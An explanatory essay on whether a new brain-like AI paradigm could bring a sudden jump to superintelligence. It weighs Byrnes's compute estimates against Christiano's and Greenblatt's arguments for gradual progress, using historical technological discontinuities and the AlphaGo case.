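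Byrnes guesses that a system built on this algorithm could reach human level on about one gaming GPU, including all its training. It would need about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take 2×10²². Ten H100 chips, each at a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish that in 23 days, which roughly fits the couple of weeks Byrnes expects a training run might last. Cannell estimates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, or 5 to 500 times as much. Byrnes's figure can therefore be right only if the brain does less useful computation than Cannell thinks, or if a machine can learn with less computation than a brain uses.

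Byrnes also expects the last stage of development to be short, with 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first version that does anything impressive and one that far outperforms people in essentially every field. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* puts the same stage at millions of person-years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to develop human-level understanding from nothing, and he sees no reason it would stop at that level.

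This is consistent with the view, which Byrnes also favours, that research soon exhausts a given approach. Suppose language models could become only 3 times as efficient as they are now, while a new class of system could be 10,000 times as efficient. A researcher who tested only changes to language models would correctly find little room for improvement, and would learn nothing about the factor of 10,000. If other researchers then got close to the new class's ceiling within a year or two, most of the gain would arrive almost at once. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives two reasons to expect that speed. The new systems would not depend on collecting better data, and cheap training runs would let people test ideas quickly.

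### An easier algorithm, or only a different one?

The cortex proves that a physical system can learn this way, but the method may still be too complex for people to find soon. One of Byrnes's readers estimates that about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain, which is small for software but equals roughly 500 pages of text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed reply to Byrnes, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet developing that core took many years of research. He considers the brain far more complex, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

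Some of that complexity may be knowledge that evolution built in. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model that never saw grammatical text would not start producing it. He uses this to argue that brains do more than imitate, but it could equally mean that children inherit a strong bias towards certain kinds of grammar. If so, an engineer who copied only the cortex's learning rule would get a slower learner than a child, and would have to supply the missing bias by design or make up for it with extra training.

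The missing part may also lie outside the cortex. A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) thought that the cortex, roughly like a Transformer, builds a model that predicts the world. On that view, language models lack an equivalent of the brain's deeper structures, and developers could add one to their current design. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know about the other components, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help.

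Another reader noted that several rivals to the Transformer, including xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as it does but not much better. The reader thought this suggested a shared limit that only scale can overcome. Someone else replied that the limit might belong to the general approach, since all these designs are neural networks trained in much the same way on much the same text. Comparing them can't show which explanation is right, because none of the rivals differs enough from the Transformer.

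People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, which is still hard to explain unless brains do something that current models don't. The cortex is therefore good evidence that a far more data-efficient learner is possible, though it is only weak evidence that a single gaming GPU could train one.

### How often do technologies jump?

Christiano expects AI to improve without a jump of this size because important technologies usually do. New inventions tend to start out weak, and few people work on them until they become more useful. As they improve, they attract money and competitors, who try many approaches and find the easy improvements early. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a breakthrough, but others had to make it much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. Christiano thinks deep learning has already reached that stage.

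Yudkowsky objects that steady progress in the parts of a technology does not guarantee steady progress in its effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. A 0.2% difference in how many neutrons each one produces changes the final count nearly 500-million-fold.

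Researchers have tried to measure how common such jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) defines the size of a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 would be 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it would come 95 years early.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Many of these trends were too irregular to predict with confidence. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The researchers had also chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their counts as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately surveyed 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps, and estimated that about four would pass the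 stricter test.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Jumps were much more common in single features than in how well a product did its job. This supports Christiano, although six trends are too few to prove much. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten largest events, several of which were less useful than they look. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message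 of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the damage they did. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman says that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

Other cases fit Byrnes's picture better. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. A rival to language models could likewise improve for years with little notice until it could do something they cannot.

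Physicists once misjudged the limits of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. They thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. The older materials may well have been near their limit, but a different class of material had a much higher one.

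### Are these the right comparisons?

Measuring a jump by the years of usual progress it equals makes it look small in a fast-moving field. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a gain worth ten years of that growth would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million-fold. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet in image recognition, but a much smaller jump could still make a forecast wrong. Going from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP to Byrnes's figure of 2×10²² would cut compute 25,000-fold, equal to a little over six years of growth.

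That figure assumes the two systems can do the same things. If Byrnes is right that no amount of compute would let a language model run a company alone, the compute-equivalent gain on that task has no finite value. AI Impacts treats the first appearance of an ability separately from jumps in an existing trend, because every measure has to rise from zero once. Its record is therefore better evidence of how fast an ability improves than of whether a new kind of ability will appear.

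The usual argument also depends on many people looking for better designs. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, and his counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. AI developers spend billions, far more than anyone spent on improving suitcases, but most of the money goes to language models, so the search for alternatives may be more like a neglected field than a mature industry.

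### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

The sharpest dispute about a jump within AI is over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky thinks it should have surprised anyone who expected smooth progress. In a 2021 conversation with him, Christiano tried to work out how large the jump was.

Christiano first measured progress in "stones", each a fixed difference in playing strength. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, and one of those stones came from using more compute during play, so it was close to the trend. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo. (Christiano calls it AlphaZero, the name of a later program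 that also played chess.) He put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, about three of them due to compute, and called that roughly six years of progress.

He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a rating in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The newer program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year:

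3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress in about 5 years, or 11 years ahead

At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. That suggested 7 to 9 years, but Christiano's final estimate was about 10, which he acknowledged was a lot more than he had first said.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure of Go strength after the fact because they made the progress look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Shulman had used the same trend, along with the strength of the version that played Fan Hui, to bet on AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. Christiano and Shulman also stress that few people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind, which raised spending enormously.

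A lead of ten years would just meet AI Impacts' definition of a jump. Christiano can explain such a lead without giving up his view, because Go was a small field and a rich company entered it. But by the same reasoning, a jump is more likely wherever a promising approach has had little funding, and Byrnes thinks the next paradigm is such an approach.

### Would a weaker version come first?

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt accepts that a better paradigm may exist but disputes how suddenly it would arrive. He argues that someone will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the full one. Developers could combine that version with language models, and its benefits would become part of the existing trend. He expects the new design to work first on an enormous cluster of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming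 GPU, someone with far more compute will have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help, because he thinks imitation would hinder a brain-like system. A smart person who hears a claim that makes no sense to her asks what it means, and an added module that made her repeat the claim in similar situations would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt replies that people learn from one another too, whatever one calls it, and that a brain's algorithm would probably do better with some changes and 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data. This disagreement is easier to test than most, because researchers with an early brain-like system could try it with and without imitation.

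Another commenter supposed that the brain relies on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each should have been useful when it appeared, and engineers who found only some of them should get a weaker but working system. One reply was that engineers may find the innovations in a different order. The modern steam engine developed from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

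The two also disagree about how fast a system would pass through the human range. Byrnes bases his view on AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt looked at a published training curve for AlphaGo Zero, in which one version rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. That took less than three times the compute. However, a curve from a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that ten times the compute moved the program up by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

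Greenblatt expects lower returns, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, when AI systems match top humans more generally. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. Whether this would slow developers down depends on how much compute they start from. Starting from Byrnes's 2×10²² FLOP, a developer could increase compute 25,000-fold before matching Grok 4's training run, which existing data centres can handle. If the new design first works on the largest clusters, as Greenblatt expects, the same increase would require years of building chip factories and power stations.

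### A problem that resisted search

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a better paradigm could exist without anyone having found it yet, just as nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859 and carries a $1 million prize. Byrnes thought the proof might turn out to be elegant even if it took a very long time to find.

A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. It confirms that a famous problem with a large reward can remain unsolved through 167 years of search and still have a solution. Byrnes's argument depends most on this part of the analogy. The proof does not show that a better learning algorithm exists, or that one would be simple.

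The proof also weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine or a programming library, and that people would discover whatever comes next. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is more than an ordinary aid, at least in mathematics. Inventing a learning algorithm is different because a computer can check a proof line by line, while researchers have to test a new training method in experiments. The agents in Epoch AI's test failed to match a recent human training method even with thousands of GPU-hours. If later systems do better, a new paradigm will become more likely.

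A discovery of that kind would also fit Greenblatt's picture better than a small group's sudden success would, because powerful AI would already be doing much of the world's research by then. Byrnes says he isn't sure this matters, since he is mainly concerned with what happens after the new paradigm arrives.

### Who is looking for an alternative?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that needing a new paradigm does not necessarily mean human-level AI is far away, as people often assume, because that depends on how new the paradigm has to be. Alexander arranges the main discoveries behind language models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning around 2010 and the Transformer in 2017, to chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A successor that keeps the Transformer but nothing later has to replace about seven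 years of discoveries. One that starts again from modern deep learning has to replace about 14 years, and one that abandons neural networks has to replace about 70.

These intervals are only a rough guide, since the field is now much larger and has far more compute. Alexander also expects developers to put much more effort into finding alternatives if scaling stops working, so a stall might not last long. While language models keep improving, developers have less reason to look, which makes a breakthrough less likely.

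Greenblatt also points out that experiments have become cheaper. He estimates that a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, about 3×10²³ FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one such experiment, so we can infer less from their failure to find a brain-like algorithm than decades of effort might suggest. Even if progress on language models stalled, Greenblatt would put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20%. He also thinks it might need far more compute, closer to the amount evolution used.

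The best-funded alternatives are "world models", which learn how an environment changes and responds to actions. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The company has raised $1.03 billion to build systems with lasting memory that can reason and plan, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code but thinks they will never lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still called them a dead end in July 2026. AMI had given no date for its first world model when it announced the funding.

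AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes two other world model companies. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, founded World Labs. Louis Castricato thought the fundamental research on language models was over, so he left his doctorate on them to start Overworld. The term "world model" covers anything from robot control to video games, and Li calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. A company could therefore succeed with a world model without having found a more efficient way to learn.

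These projects are also easier to watch than the ones Byrnes worries about. He expects the important steps to come from researchers who test small models and publish their papers and code long before the results look impressive. Some of that work may already be a decade old.

### What each side expects to see next

Byrnes expects language models to keep improving but never to run large projects entirely without human help. He thinks the next paradigm may be 5 to 25 years away and will look unimpressive until two years or less before it produces superintelligence. Its developers may never release a commercial product between that point and superintelligence. A language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company alone would refute his claim about the limits of current AI.

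Christiano expects early versions of any important new approach to earn money and attract investment for years before they transform the world. Greenblatt expects them to need huge clusters and to work alongside language models. Both views will gain support if a rival design first appears as a useful but expensive addition to existing systems, while Byrnes's view will gain support if the design goes from toy problems to outperforming experts on a few chips.

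The dispute is hard to settle early because the sides agree about much of what happens before the jump. Rohin Shah, another participant in the 2021 discussions, doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could find a bet that would settle it in time. Shulman did name one warning sign, a huge and sudden improvement in automated programming or competition mathematics. It would have to come from a single discovery, not from more compute, and be much larger than the gain from the Transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his view, though he did not predict it for the next three years.

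The first reasoning models brought a sudden improvement of roughly this kind, but a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates a tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics tests, equal to about 17 months of growth in training compute. That is well below most estimates of the Transformer's gain in large training runs.
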